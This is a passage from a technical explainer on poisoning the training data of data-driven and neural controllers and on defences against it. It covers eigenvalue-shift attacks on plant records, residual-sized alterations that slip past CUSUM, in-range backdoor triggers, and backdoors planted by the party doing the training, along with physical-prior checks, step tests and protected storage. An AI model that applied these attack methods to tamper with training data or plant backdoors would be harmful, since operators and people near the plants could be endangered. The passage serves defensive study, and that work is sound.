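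This range is precise enough. If the estimate of a is correct, a designer who aims for a closed loop of 0 causes a runaway only below the earlier limit of 0.237, and one who aims for 0.5 causes a runaway only below about 0.105.

### Testing the claim that every design fails

Digge and colleagues make the broader claim, described earlier, that an attacker who knows neither the plant nor the design method can alter the recorded states so that every controller that stabilises the plant described by the altered data destabilises the real one.

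The false record describes a plant with the state matrix A + δI, where I is the identity matrix and |δ| is at least 2, and with B unchanged. Each closed-loop eigenvalue the designer computes is therefore the actual eigenvalue plus δ. When the designer gives all the computed eigenvalues magnitudes below 1, the actual ones all have magnitudes above 1.

In the vessel example, the poisoned data make the true coefficient of 0.9 look like either 2.9 or −1.1. In the first case, a designer who wants a closed-loop coefficient of 0.5 chooses a gain of −4.8, and the real closed-loop coefficient is −1.5. In the second, the designer chooses a gain of +3.2, and the real one is 2.5. Both real loops are unstable, as they would be for any other target between −1 and 1.

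Digge and colleagues also prove that a uniform shift smaller than 2 leaves at least one safe design, but the designer cannot tell which design is safe. If a pole at 0.9 appears in the data as 2.5, a shift of 1.6, a designer who aims for a closed-loop pole at 0.5 chooses a gain of −4. That gain puts the real closed-loop pole at −1.1, so the loop is unstable.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the designer knows nothing about A or B. An engineer who knows that the vessel settles by itself can reject the record, although knowing this didn't help against the score-preserving changes. The same is true of any plant that is stable without control. The true eigenvalues of such a plant all have magnitude less than 1, so adding a number of magnitude 2 or more gives each of them a magnitude greater than 1. The fitted model would be unstable in every direction, and the engineer would know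 that the plant isn't.

Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor that really is unstable, so this argument would not have helped its operators. Its eigenvalues are about 1.22, 1.01, 0.60 and 0.42. The attack used δ = −2, which turns them into −0.78, −0.99, −1.40 and −1.58. A negative eigenvalue means that a motion changes sign at every step even if nobody touches the inputs. In a linear plant that changes continuously and is sampled at regular intervals with its inputs held between samples, negative eigenvalues can only occur in equal pairs. These four are all different, so no such reactor could have produced the record. (A plant that contains its own digital controllers can be an exception.)

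The false record would also have looked odd on a plot. Over the 15 steps of the experiment, the fastest motion of the real reactor grows about 20-fold, while that of the reactor in the false record grows about 950-fold. Digge and colleagues' plots show the altered states moving far from the true ones within a few steps. The attack still worked when they added random measurement errors of up to 0.05, but the simulation included no check on whether the recorded reactor was plausible.

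A step test is a more direct way to find out. The operator raises the heater by one unit, leaves it there and watches the temperature, reading it from the instrument and not from the stored file. The table shows how far the temperature should have risen, in degrees, according to several models:

| Plant | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vessel (0.9, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.36 | 3.26 |
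| Reversed temperatures (0.9, −0.5) | −0.50 | −0.95 | −1.36 | −3.26 |
| Shifted up by 2 (2.9, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.95 | 6.16 | about 11,000 |
| Shifted down by 2 (−1.1, 0.5) | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.56 | −0.38 |
| Weak heater (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Noise adds an uncertainty of about 0.1 degrees after one step and 0.2 after ten, so ten steps are enough to rule out every false model in the table. One step is not enough, because the attack leaves B unchanged and the shifted plants react to the heater exactly as the real vessel does until the second step.

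The step test won't catch the harmless alteration that makes the heater look 6 percent stronger, because the difference after ten steps is no larger than the noise. On an unstable plant, the operator should leave the existing controller running and add small steps to its commands, because an open-loop test could cause a runaway.

Digge and colleagues acknowledge that their uniform shift is large and suggest that an attacker who pushes only the motions closest to instability might need much smaller changes. Such an attack would no longer be guaranteed to work against every design, but the resulting plant could look plausible. Rejecting a shift of 2 is therefore a minimum requirement for a check based on prior knowledge.

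### Fitting the data within what the designer knows

So far the analyst has fitted a model without constraints and then checked it for anything implausible. This works for a model with two coefficients but not for one with hundreds. The analyst can instead write prior knowledge of the plant as conditions on the coefficients, then check whether any model satisfies those conditions and is consistent with the data.

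Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis*, write each fact as a linear equation in the coefficients of A and B. The fact can be a known value, a zero, a symmetry or a fixed row sum. For example, if several rooms exchange heat only with one another, a temperature they all share will not change, so each row of A must add up to 1.

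The real plant satisfies all correct prior knowledge about it. If the data are genuine and the noise assumption is right, the plant is also one of the compatible models, meaning the models that could have produced the data. At least one compatible model must then fit the prior knowledge. If none does, the data, the noise assumption or the prior knowledge is wrong. Finding one does not prove that the data are genuine, because a false plant may also fit the prior knowledge.

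Zhang and colleagues then distinguish two conclusions about a property such as stability. The data are strongly informative if every model in the overlap has the property, and weakly informative if at least one does. For example, the vessel's production records fit any pair with a − 0.8b = 0.5. For these pairs, the vessel is stable without control only if b is below 0.625, so the records alone do not show whether it is stable. If physics puts b between 0.40 and 0.55, then a must lie between 0.82 and 0.94, and every remaining model is stable. If an independent fact contradicted this range for a, the analyst would have found a problem in the records, even though they are too poor to estimate a and b on their own.

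The noise assumption matters as much as the other facts. Russo notes that if the noise may take any value, the true plant always remains compatible with the poisoned data. Every other plant does too, so the check can't reject anything. If the designer can estimate in advance which models clean data would allow, Russo suggests comparing that set with the one the file allows and treating a large difference as a sign of poisoning.

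With random noise there is no sharp boundary between compatible and incompatible models, but the analyst can fit the model twice, once freely and once within the known ranges, and compare the average squared residuals. For the reversed temperatures, the free fit gives the usual 0.01. Requiring only that b not be negative raises this to 0.26, and requiring at least 0.40 raises it to 0.82. Both exceed the ordinary residual test's threshold of 0.0117, so the test raises an alarm. Tsuboi and colleagues' score already allows for such ranges, but it did not detect the reversal because they assumed that the designer had none for B.

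A restricted model usually fits slightly worse even on unpoisoned data, so a small increase in error is no cause for concern, but an 82-fold increase must have another explanation. As Sivaranjani and colleagues argue, a model consistent with the physics will probably predict new situations better despite the poorer fit.

Some software imposes these restrictions automatically, which can hide the problem. *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) keeps the weights of its heating and cooling networks positive, so that the model can't learn a reversed effect. Such a model trained on reversed records would still have the right sign, but its strength could be badly wrong. For the vessel, a lower limit of 0.40 on b would lead to a gain of −1 and a safe closed loop of 0.4, while a lower limit of 0.05 would lead to a gain of −8 and a runaway. The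 signs in the finished model would look normal in either case, so the residuals need checking as well.

### Listing and applying prior knowledge

The following procedure uses the vessel as its example.

1. Write the list before anyone opens the file, and note where each fact comes from. Drawings, rating plates, conservation laws and operators' experience are good sources. A model that someone fitted to the same historian last year is not, because it may contain the same false records.

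2. Include at least one fact about how the plant moves by itself and one about how it reacts to each input. For the vessel, operators might report that a deviation halves in 5 to 13 steps, which puts a between 0.87 and 0.95. The heater's rating puts b between 0.40 and 0.55. Add the size of the noise and the way each sensor reading depends on the state. Shinohara and colleagues point out that if this last relation is known and there are enough redundant sensors, detecting and locating false readings becomes possible.

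3. Give every range two sides, and make it wide enough that the people who know the plant would be surprised to see a value outside it. A range that is too narrow will reject honest data, and colleagues will soon learn to ignore it.

4. Check which alterations each fact could expose. The table does this for the two-vessel plant, assuming equal noise. If the answer is "no" all the way down a column, look for another fact.

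| Known fact | All temperatures reversed | Thermometers swapped | Plant shifted by −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable without control | No | No | Yes |
| Exact coefficients of A | No | Yes | Yes |
| No negative coefficient in A or B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heater acts only on the first vessel | No | Yes | No |
| Response to a step over several time steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

5. Fit the model freely and compare each coefficient with its range, allowing for the estimation error. Then fit it again within the ranges and test the residuals. Do this even if the controller comes from a direct method that needs no model.

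6. Test the proposed gain on plants from the list, without using the file. For the vessel, the closed loop a + bK is most extreme at the ends of the two ranges. A gain of −0.8 gives values between 0.43 and 0.63, so it is safe throughout. The gain of +0.8 from the reversed record gives at least 1.19, which is unstable for every plant on the list. With several state variables, checking the ends of the ranges may not be enough. *Combining Prior Knowledge and Data for Robust Controller Design* (2020) describes a method that guarantees stability for all the plants that the facts and the data allow, and reports better performance than with data alone.

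7. Run a step test if the plant permits it, and compare several time steps with the model's prediction.

8. If something conflicts, stop the design and investigate both sides. A new heater, a half-empty vessel or a reversed sign convention can make an old fact wrong. The analyst should correct the list only on evidence from outside the file, because widening a range until the data fit removes the check.

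## Screening the data used to train neural controllers

An engineer can compare the vessel's two coefficients with a written range, but cannot do the same for a neural world model, because no single weight represents the heater's strength. The designer can still check that the model predicts a higher temperature when the heater power rises. Residual tests are weakened more, because no formula gives the size of a neural network's errors on clean data. An analyst has to measure those errors on trusted records and then check whether the errors on new records differ.

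### Comparing new records with a trusted model

Developers often train a world model on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of records from the machine where it will run. Hu and colleagues regard the machine's records as the easier target.

The analyst can use the model from the first stage to predict the next state in each new record, then divide the length of the residual by the length of the prediction. An unusually large ratio makes a record suspect. The average ratio over the file, called the data-level deviation, shows whether the file fits the model worse than clean records do.

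Hu and colleagues tested this on twelve simulated robot tasks. Their main target was TD-MPC2, a published controller that uses its world model to compare 512 candidate action sequences, each three steps long, and carries out the first action of the best one. The model had learned from a million clean transitions. Fine-tuning used 5,000 more, and the attacker could replace the recorded next state in at most 10 percent of them. The return in the table is the total reward, averaged over ten repetitions:

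| Task | Return, clean | Return, altered | Data-level deviation, clean and altered | Model's own error, clean and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog running | 637 | 478 | 0.051, 0.052 | 0.052, 0.064 |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 775 | 0.090, 0.090 | 0.092, 0.110 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 806 | 0.028, 0.034 | 0.026, 0.036 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,641 | 0.080, 0.081 | 0.080, 0.171 |
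| Robot arm playing soccer | 1,724 | 1,479 | 0.046, 0.051 | 0.033, 0.064 |

The running dog lost a quarter of its return, but the average deviation across the whole data file rose by only 0.001. This average understates the change in the altered records, because at least nine tenths of the records were untouched. Even so, the altered records deviated by only about 0.01 more than before. The attack kept each change close to the size of the reference model's ordinary errors, so a threshold on those errors could not easily detect the changes.

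The damage varied widely. The cheetah lost only 4 percent of its return. On the pushing task, randomly altering the same share of records reduced the return to 1,476, lower than the planned alterations did, so even an unsophisticated attacker may do harm.

TD-MPC2 converts the sensor readings into 512 internal numbers and predicts those. The main experiments favoured the attacker by changing these numbers directly. Someone who tampers with a historian has to find false sensor readings that produce the same effect and pass the range checks and physical checks described earlier. Hu and colleagues did build false raw readings in a preliminary test on two tasks. The average return fell by about a fifth, but it varied so much between episodes that the size of the effect is uncertain.

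### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, looks for errors that are unremarkable one at a time but persist. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − κ).

Here r(t) is the amount by which the error at step t exceeds its normal value, and κ is an allowance that the analyst subtracts at every step. On clean data the total keeps falling back to zero. The analyst raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

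If tampering raises every residual of the vessel by 0.05 degrees, half the standard deviation of the noise, no single residual looks odd. With an allowance of 0.025 degrees and a threshold of 1.1, a clean 200-step experiment raises a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, and the tampering sets off the alarm after about 40 steps on average. But if only one residual in ten rises by 0.05 degrees, the average rise is 0.005 degrees, which is less than the allowance, so the total rarely builds up.

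Hu and colleagues used the length of the residual minus the median length on clean records. They set the allowance in proportion to the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a clean value from that median. Each trajectory's score was the highest total it reached. For the pushing task, they calibrated the detector on 500 clean trajectories and tested it on 50 clean and 50 altered ones.

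The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.864 against crude tampering, which did little to keep the changes small. It flagged 20 of the 50 altered trajectories and 3 of the 50 clean ones. Its ROC-AUC was 0.509, barely better than guessing, against the constrained tampering in the main experiments, where it flagged 4 altered trajectories and 3 clean ones. Results for the walking humanoid were similar, with ROC-AUCs of 0.665 for crude tampering and 0.520 for constrained tampering, but they came from only ten trajectories of each kind.

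This is strong evidence against relying on the length of the residual. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence against sequential tests in general. To cause the damage an attacker intends, the altered records have to pull the model towards particular false dynamics, but the length of a residual contains no information about its direction. An analyst could group records from similar situations and check whether their residuals point the same way more often than in clean data. Nobody appears to have tried this against the attack, and an attacker who expected the test could try to evade it.

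### Dropping the records that fit worst

TRIM ranks the records by how badly they fit, discards a fixed share of the worst and trains on the rest, repeating the ranking as training proceeds. It does not raise an alarm. This method suits data with a few extreme values. For example, if someone raises a single vessel temperature by 1 degree, the affected rows rank among the worst fits.

Trimming the data worsened the walking humanoid's performance. In a test with a stronger version of the attack, the average return after fine-tuning on altered records was 521 without TRIM and 183 when TRIM discarded 20 percent of the records. The return varied by more than 300 between episodes in both cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When the records were altered in a simpler way, the average return was 727 without TRIM and 599 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the altered records caused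 TRIM to discard clean ones.

Trimming against an old model also introduces error when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose the vessel gets a new heater that raises b from 0.5 to 0.7, but the reference model still uses 0.5. The records with the strongest heating and cooling now fit the model worst, although they contain the most information about the new heater. If the designer drops the worst-fitting fifth of the records from the standard experiment and fits the rest by least squares, the estimate of b is about 0.66. An engineer should therefore examine the discarded records for what they have in common.

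### Evidence the attack could not remove

Hu and colleagues also tested a version of their attack that changes both copies of a state and so keeps the trajectories consistent. The humanoid's return was 784, compared with 775 for the inconsistent version in the main experiment and 868 without an attack. The consistent attack was weaker, but it also altered only 5 percent of the records instead of 10, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the consistency requirement. The effect on visibility is clearer, since the data-level deviation rose from 0.090 to 0.102 even though half as many records were altered. This is another reason to keep the original time series, because an attacker must then make the more visible kind of change.

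Adding clean data also helps, but it takes a lot. When Hu and colleagues kept the number of altered records at 500 and increased the file from 5,000 to 25,000 records, the humanoid's average return rose from 521 to 679. A model trained on clean data scored 866 in comparable tests.

The most useful sign of the attack was a rise in the trained model's prediction error, which was easier to detect than the changes to the data. The error rose on all twelve tasks and more than doubled on four, including the pushing task, where it went from 0.080 to 0.171.

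A designer can look for this effect before deployment by fine-tuning a trial copy and measuring its error on records that the attacker could not reach. The increase on stored records could be smaller than the one Hu and colleagues found. They measured the error while the model controlled the robot, so part of their increase may come from unusual states that a badly controlled robot gets into. An unchanged error is only weak reassurance, because a model can predict perfectly on familiar data and still be dangerous, as in the example of the vessel's production records. The designer can also measure the error after deployment, but harm may occur first.

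### Situations that disappear from the records

A controller can also learn badly because its training records no longer contain the situations it needs. Coverage is the extent to which the records include the states and actions that the new policy will encounter. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) measured coverage over sequences of several steps, then altered the rare sequences that mattered most. Poisoning 1 percent of a dataset could reduce the policy's performance by 90 percent.

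Training records can cover each correct action well but contain very few complete sequences of correct actions. Suppose the vessel overheats and a good policy would take ten correct actions in a row. If the operators in the records took the correct action half the time, independently at each step, each action is well represented, but only about one recorded episode in 1,000 contains all ten (2¹⁰ is 1,024). An attacker could corrupt those few episodes and leave the statistics of single steps almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues prove that poor coverage of sequences exponentially increases an upper bound on the learning error. The actual error can be smaller than this bound, so a gap in the records does not always cause a failure.

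Training data for a neural controller need a coverage check even when they meet the rank condition for persistent excitation. That condition ensures that the records determine a linear model, which then applies to every temperature. A neural network has no such guarantee outside the situations in its training data.

The main defence against missing episodes is to count them. Before collecting data, the designer can list the situations that the controller must handle, such as start-up, overheating and the loss of a sensor, and set a minimum number of complete episodes for each. Whoever records the data should store the counts separately from the archive. If the plant's log shows 40 episodes of overheating and the training file has 31, someone should find out what happened to the other nine. Counting won't detect false episodes, so the rare episodes should also get the closest physical checks.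 There are few enough of them that an engineer can plot every one.

TRIM may be especially likely to remove the rare episodes that coverage depends on, because a reference model usually predicts rare situations worst and TRIM discards the worst-fitting fifth of the data.

### Looking for backdoors inside the network

In a backdoor attack, the altered training records link a trigger with a harmful action. A policy trained on them works normally until the trigger appears, so its average return and average prediction error need not change. Researchers have looked for such records by studying how the trained network processes them.

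Activation clustering uses a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. The analyst trains a policy on the suspect file, runs every recorded observation through it and saves the activations of the last layer before the output. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces each record's activations to three numbers, and a clustering algorithm divides the records into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, the analyst treats the records in the smaller group as altered. The spectral signature method uses the same activations but finds the single direction in which they vary most, then removes the records that lie furthest out along it.

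Both methods assume that the network processes records with and without the trigger differently enough to separate them. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *BAFFLE*, the first study of backdoors in offline reinforcement learning data. They altered 10 percent of the records for three simulated robots and a simulated car, and trained policies with nine algorithms. Without the trigger, the policies lost only 3.4 percent of their return on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, they lost 54 to 65 percent on the robot tasks and 47 percent on the driving task. Further training on clean records barely weakened the backdoor.

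Gong and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged records that are truly altered, with recall, the share of altered records that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The two detectors scored an average of 0.14 on the robot tasks and 0.34 on the driving task. If a tenth of the records are altered, flagging every record would score 0.18, which is better than the detectors' average on the robot tasks.

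Activation clustering's scores for driving varied widely around their average, depending on which algorithm had trained the network. They were between 0.92 and 1.0 with three of the nine training algorithms, 0.68 with another and at most 0.12 with the remaining five. An analyst could therefore train several policies on a suspect file and examine the activations of each. This takes more computing time and adds false alarms, because the clustering algorithm always returns two groups, even for clean data. Gong and colleagues counted a group as altered if it held less than 35 percent of the records. Before using such a rule, an analyst should check how often it flags trusted files.

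The spectral method requires the number of records to remove as an input. Gong and colleagues set this to 1.2 times the true number of altered records, but a real analyst would not know how many records had been altered.

### Triggers within the normal range

BAFFLE's trigger for the driving task was a white patch that covered 1 percent of the camera image, and Gong and colleagues suggest that its contrast with the road made it easier to detect. Later attacks use less conspicuous triggers. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) set one measurement to a high but normal value and left the related measurements unchanged. They altered 5 percent of the records, choosing those with the most influence on training.

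On a simulated two-legged walker, a policy trained with a cautious algorithm called CQL earned a return of 3,430 without the trigger. The return fell to 452 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step, but only to 3,166 when it appeared at every twentieth. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of altered records to 10 percent, the return without the trigger fell to 2,382, a drop that an ordinary acceptance test might have caught.

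Zhao and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the policy keeps its normal return and each altered measurement stays within its usual range. They did not run a detector on the data, and several simple checks should flag the altered measurements.

Two thermometers at the top and bottom of the same tank might have a correlation of 0.95. A reading at the 95th percentile on one of them is 1.64 standard deviations above its average and passes any range check. But if the other thermometer shows an average temperature at the same time, the first reading differs from the value predicted from the second by more than five standard deviations of the prediction error. A test that predicts each sensor's reading from the others would flag it.

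The altered measurement also had the same value in every poisoned record. A continuous sensor rarely gives one precise value in 5 percent of its readings, so counting repeated values would have exposed this version of the attack. An attacker could vary the value, but other traces are harder to remove. The attack changed the state at the start of a transition but not the copy at the end of the previous transition, so comparing neighbouring records would reveal a mismatch. It also replaced the recorded action but kept the next state, which the false action did not cause, so checking the transition against a good reference model might reveal the change.

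### Backdoors in simple controllers

The vessel's controller has a single gain, so it cannot contain a hidden response to a particular temperature, but its feedback loop can still respond strongly to a disturbance with a particular rhythm. Suppose poisoned data lead to a gain of −3.6, which gives a closed-loop coefficient of −0.9. The loop is stable, and a steady disturbance of 0.1 degrees per step shifts the temperature by about 0.05 degrees. But a disturbance that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 makes the temperature swing by one degree in each direction, because each disturbance pushes it the way the loop is already moving it. With the intended gain of −0.8, the same alternating disturbance moves the temperature by less than 0.07 degrees.

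On the vessel, an operator would soon notice such a controller, since every disturbance would set off a long series of swings. In a plant with more state variables, the controller can be sensitive only in a narrow band of frequencies that ordinary operation seldom excites. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues showed in *BADControl* (2026) that poisoned data can create such a weakness in two standard vehicle controllers, neither of which contains a neural network. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies the state by a gain chosen to balance error against effort.

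In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, a vehicle further up the road triggered the attack by speeding up and slowing down at the sensitive frequency. When it used accelerations of 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared, every run with a poisoned controller ended in a crash. With gentler manoeuvres, the crash rate was 33 percent for the poisoned PID controller and 78 percent for the poisoned LQR controller. Controllers designed from clean data caused no crashes. The attack also worked on small robot vehicles in a laboratory.

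To test whether the weakness was easy to find, Burbano and colleagues used a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. The low crash count is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because the program always chose the action that brought the cars closest to a collision at the next step, whereas the crash required letting the gap grow first. The experiment also did not test whether a check on the training data would have flagged a problem.

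Control engineers have a more suitable method, which is to calculate how strongly the closed loop amplifies an oscillation at each frequency and look for a peak. For the poisoned LQR cruise controller, the peak was 14.3 decibels, or about fivefold amplification. The calculation needs a plant model that does not come from the suspect file, because a false model could hide the peak. Without such a model, an operator can add small oscillations to a sensor signal or setpoint and measure the response, with the usual safety limits in place.

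Burbano and colleagues also examined two defences. Regularisation lowered the peak in three of four cases but did not change it for the LQR cruise controller. A more conservative design method guarantees a limit on the peak as long as no recorded value has changed by more than a chosen amount. They still advise developers to audit the sources of their data.

### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary pattern

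*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. This is a reason to expect that neither attackers nor detectors will gain a permanent advantage, though both could keep improving in turn.

If someone pastes hats onto the cat pictures used to train an image classifier, the classifier learns to associate hats with cats, and adding a hat to a picture of another animal can make it answer "cat". But a collection of photographs that nobody has altered could contain the same pattern by chance. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a classifier trained on the popular ImageNet collection answer "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training data. A detector that looks only at the images and labels has no basis for flagging the hats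 but accepting the tennis balls.

The same ambiguity arises in control data. Suppose the vessel's records include a sensor on the lid, and operators always turn the heater off when the lid opens. A policy trained on these records learns to do the same. An attacker who wanted to stop the heater with a false lid signal could plant records with this pattern. Only someone who knows why the operators turn the heater off can tell a sensible safety rule from a backdoor.

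Every detector relies on an assumption, and an attacker who violates that assumption can escape detection. Activation clustering and spectral signatures depend on altered records forming a separate group in the network's activations. Other methods require that the trigger be small, or that training on altered records not improve the model's performance on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that an extra example of it changes the model's behaviour more than an extra example of any other feature. This assumption has the advantage of being tied to the attack's success, since a trigger with little effect on the model is of little use to the attacker.

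In eight experiments on small images, their method raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger to between 83 and 85 percent, from as low as 11 percent without a defence. In the first experiment, activation clustering left that accuracy unchanged at 20 percent. The new method lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points and required training 100,000 models for each experiment, more than most designers of controllers could manage. The assumption can still fail in control, where the strongest feature in a file may be a genuine emergency signal, and removing those records would make the controller less safe.

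### Assumptions that physics can supply

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost nothing is known about how collections of images are distributed. A plant is different, because its records have to obey the laws that govern it. Several facts that are usually available can expose altered records:

| Fact about the plant | What it can expose | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Each state ends one transition and starts the next | A trigger written into only one copy | A trigger written into both |
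| The next state follows from the state and the action | A false action, or a trigger the plant could not have produced | Changes smaller than the noise or the model's error |
| Related sensors move together | One reading changed on its own | Consistent changes to all related readings |
| A known formula gives the reward | A false reward for a harmful action | False measurements that earn a genuine reward |

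The reward is often the easiest part of the training data to check. The attacks in BAFFLE and CS-GBA had to attach high rewards to harmful actions, because otherwise most training algorithms would learn to avoid those actions. In the insulin study by Deng and colleagues, the reward depends only on the patient's glucose. If a designer recalculates every reward from the measurements and ignores the stored values, the attacker's simplest method, altering the stored rewards, no longer works. This doesn't protect policies trained only to imitate recorded actions, because that training doesn't use the reward.

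Checking data against physical laws is much less useful when the trigger has no physical effect. A white patch on the road, the text on a warning sign or the colour of a passing van doesn't change how a car steers, so data containing one of these triggers can still obey the laws of motion. An attacker has thousands of such details to choose from in camera images, but few when a controller reads only a few temperatures and pressures.

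A controller is easier to check if the designer leaves out inputs it does not need. For each remaining input, the designer can write down how it should affect the action, then vary it in a simulation while keeping the rest fixed. If a small change in an apparently irrelevant reading makes the policy turn up the heater in an overheated vessel, the designer can reject the policy without knowing whether an attacker or an accident of the data caused the fault. This search can be fairly thorough for a handful of inputs, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of possible camera images.

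### When the trainer is the attacker

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that detection is impossible in certain cases, but it considers a different attacker, an outside company that a customer pays to train a classifier. For two simple types of network, the company can plant a backdoor that lets it secretly change the classifier's answers. No efficient algorithm can find this backdoor, even with full access to the network and its training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as cryptographers believe.

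The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed records, unaltered, and tampers only with the random numbers that the program uses. The controller could contain a backdoor even though the records would correctly pass every check on the data.

The result therefore does not prove that poisoned data can escape every test. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because earlier research had found traces of them in the network's activations. The low scores in BAFFLE are consistent with this, since they show that two tests missed most altered records, while the definition requires every efficient test to fail.

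If an outside company trained the network, a clean dataset doesn't rule out tampering during training, so anyone vetting the controller also needs evidence of how it was trained. The customer can prevent tampering with the random numbers used in training by choosing them and then either repeating the training independently or requiring proof that the company ran the agreed program with them. The problem is harder when the customer relies on the company's expertise to choose the training program, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

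## Choosing which data must be protected at the source

The checks described so far all rely on something from outside the file, such as a trusted noise level, a known sign or a clean reference model. Shinohara and colleagues prove that if an attacker can change some of the records at will, no test that uses only the file can certify that nobody did. An operator therefore has to decide, before the experiment begins, which records an attacker must not be able to reach.

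### Two plants and one file

For example, a heated, sealed tank of gas might have two sensors. The thermometer's readings T go to protected storage, while the pressure gauge's readings go to a shared drive. The pressure in kilopascals is a fixed multiple of T, but the designer does not know the multiple. Every pressure recorded in the file is exactly 2T.

If a file records a pressure of 2T, the true pressure may be 2T and the file untouched, or the true pressure may be 3T and someone may have subtracted T from every stored value. The two files are identical. A detector is a rule that takes a file and returns "attack" or "no attack", so it must return the same answer in both cases. It therefore either raises a false alarm on the untouched file or misses the tampering. Random error in the pressure gauge does not help, because subtracting T leaves that error unchanged.

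The general proof works the same way for linear plants with any number of sensors:

1. Take a clean record in which at least one sensor's readings are not all zero.
2. Imagine a second plant with the same dynamics, except that one unprotected sensor reads its old value plus α times that sensor's reading.
3. Let an attacker subtract the added part from the second plant's stored values. The two files now match.

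In the tank, α is 1. A designer could not exclude the second plant on technical grounds, because its inputs can still steer every state variable and its sensors still reveal the whole state.

Alarms can still be useful despite this result. Suppose a noise-free file records pressures of 200 and 290 at different moments, both at T = 100. No fixed multiple of T can produce both, so an alarm would be justified. But any detector that passes at least one clean file will also pass some poisoned file, so a pass never guarantees that a file is clean.

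### Why the pressure record cannot guarantee a safe pressure

Suppose the pressure must stay below 250 kilopascals. At T = 100, the pressure is a safe 200 if the multiple is 2, but 300 if the multiple is 3, which is over the limit. A designer who trusted the file would allow temperatures up to 125, where the pressure could be 375.

If the tampering can be arbitrary, the pressure record does not narrow down which plants are possible. For example, a plant with a pressure of 5T fits the protected temperatures, and it also fits the whole file because someone could have subtracted 3T from the pressure readings. The same reasoning applies to any plant that fits the protected temperatures, so the full file is compatible with exactly the same plants as its protected part. The pressure readings therefore don't help a designer who wants a guarantee that holds for all of these plants. The highest safe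 temperature is 83 if the pressure is 3T and 50 if it is 5T, and no positive temperature is safe for every multiple.

Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every measurement with a hard safety limit belongs in protected storage. They claim only that checking the file cannot rule out the real plant exceeding its limit, not that the plant will exceed it.

But many decisions do not need a worst-case guarantee. Suppose that, before seeing the file, the designer considers 2T and 3T equally likely and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that someone altered the file to show the wrong one. If the file shows 2T, then 2T is 99 percent likely. That may be enough for choosing a setting that saves energy, but not for one that keeps the tank from bursting.

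### Limits on the tampering

The impossibility result assumes the attacker can change unprotected values by any amount. If the attacker could change each pressure value by at most 10 kilopascals, the true pressure at T = 100 would lie between 190 and 210 kilopascals. The designer still could not tell whether anyone had altered the file, but the tank would be safe either way.

A coarse but protected record can provide such a limit. For example, once per shift an operator might note the gauge reading in a paper log, accurate to 10 kilopascals. The log is too sparse and imprecise for designing a controller but is enough to reject a multiple of 3 when the file shows 2.

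Limiting the number of altered channels is less useful. The attacker in the tank example altered only one channel, yet a designer who knew that at most one was false could not tell whether the pressure was 2T or 3T.

### Known relations between sensors

The result also assumes that the designer does not know how the readings depend on the plant's state. If the designer knows the tank's volume from the drawings and the amount of gas from the filling log, they can calculate the multiple from the gas law, and a file with a different multiple must be wrong.

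When the relations between several sensors are known, an analyst can also identify which sensors are false. According to *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), up to s false sensors can be identified if and only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s sensors are removed. Three thermometers in the same tank satisfy this condition for s = 1. If they read 100, 100 and 130, and at most one is false, it must be the one that reads 130. With only two thermometers, reading 100 and 130, the analyst can tell that at least one is false but not which.

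This condition applies when the same sensors are false throughout. That is a reasonable assumption for live attacks, because taking over a sensor takes time, but someone with write access to an archive can alter a different column in every row. Comparing the three thermometers row by row still helps in that case, provided that no row contains more than one false value.

### A stretch that the attacker missed

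If only part of the record is false, the boundary between true and false data can reveal the tampering. Suppose the tank's file shows a pressure of 3T for the first hour and 2T afterwards. The change is suspicious even to someone who does not know which multiple of T is right.

*Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) extends this idea to plants whose structure is unknown. The method slides a window along the record and counts how many numbers can vary freely in a block of q consecutive steps. A block of two steps from the tank contains two heater settings, two temperatures and two pressures. On clean data, the two heater settings and the starting temperature determine the rest, so only three of the six numbers are free. When the window reaches a block in which the multiple changes, the count rises to four.

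With m inputs and p sensors, the method is certain to detect the change if the file contains an unaltered stretch of at least

(m + p + 1)q − 1 steps,

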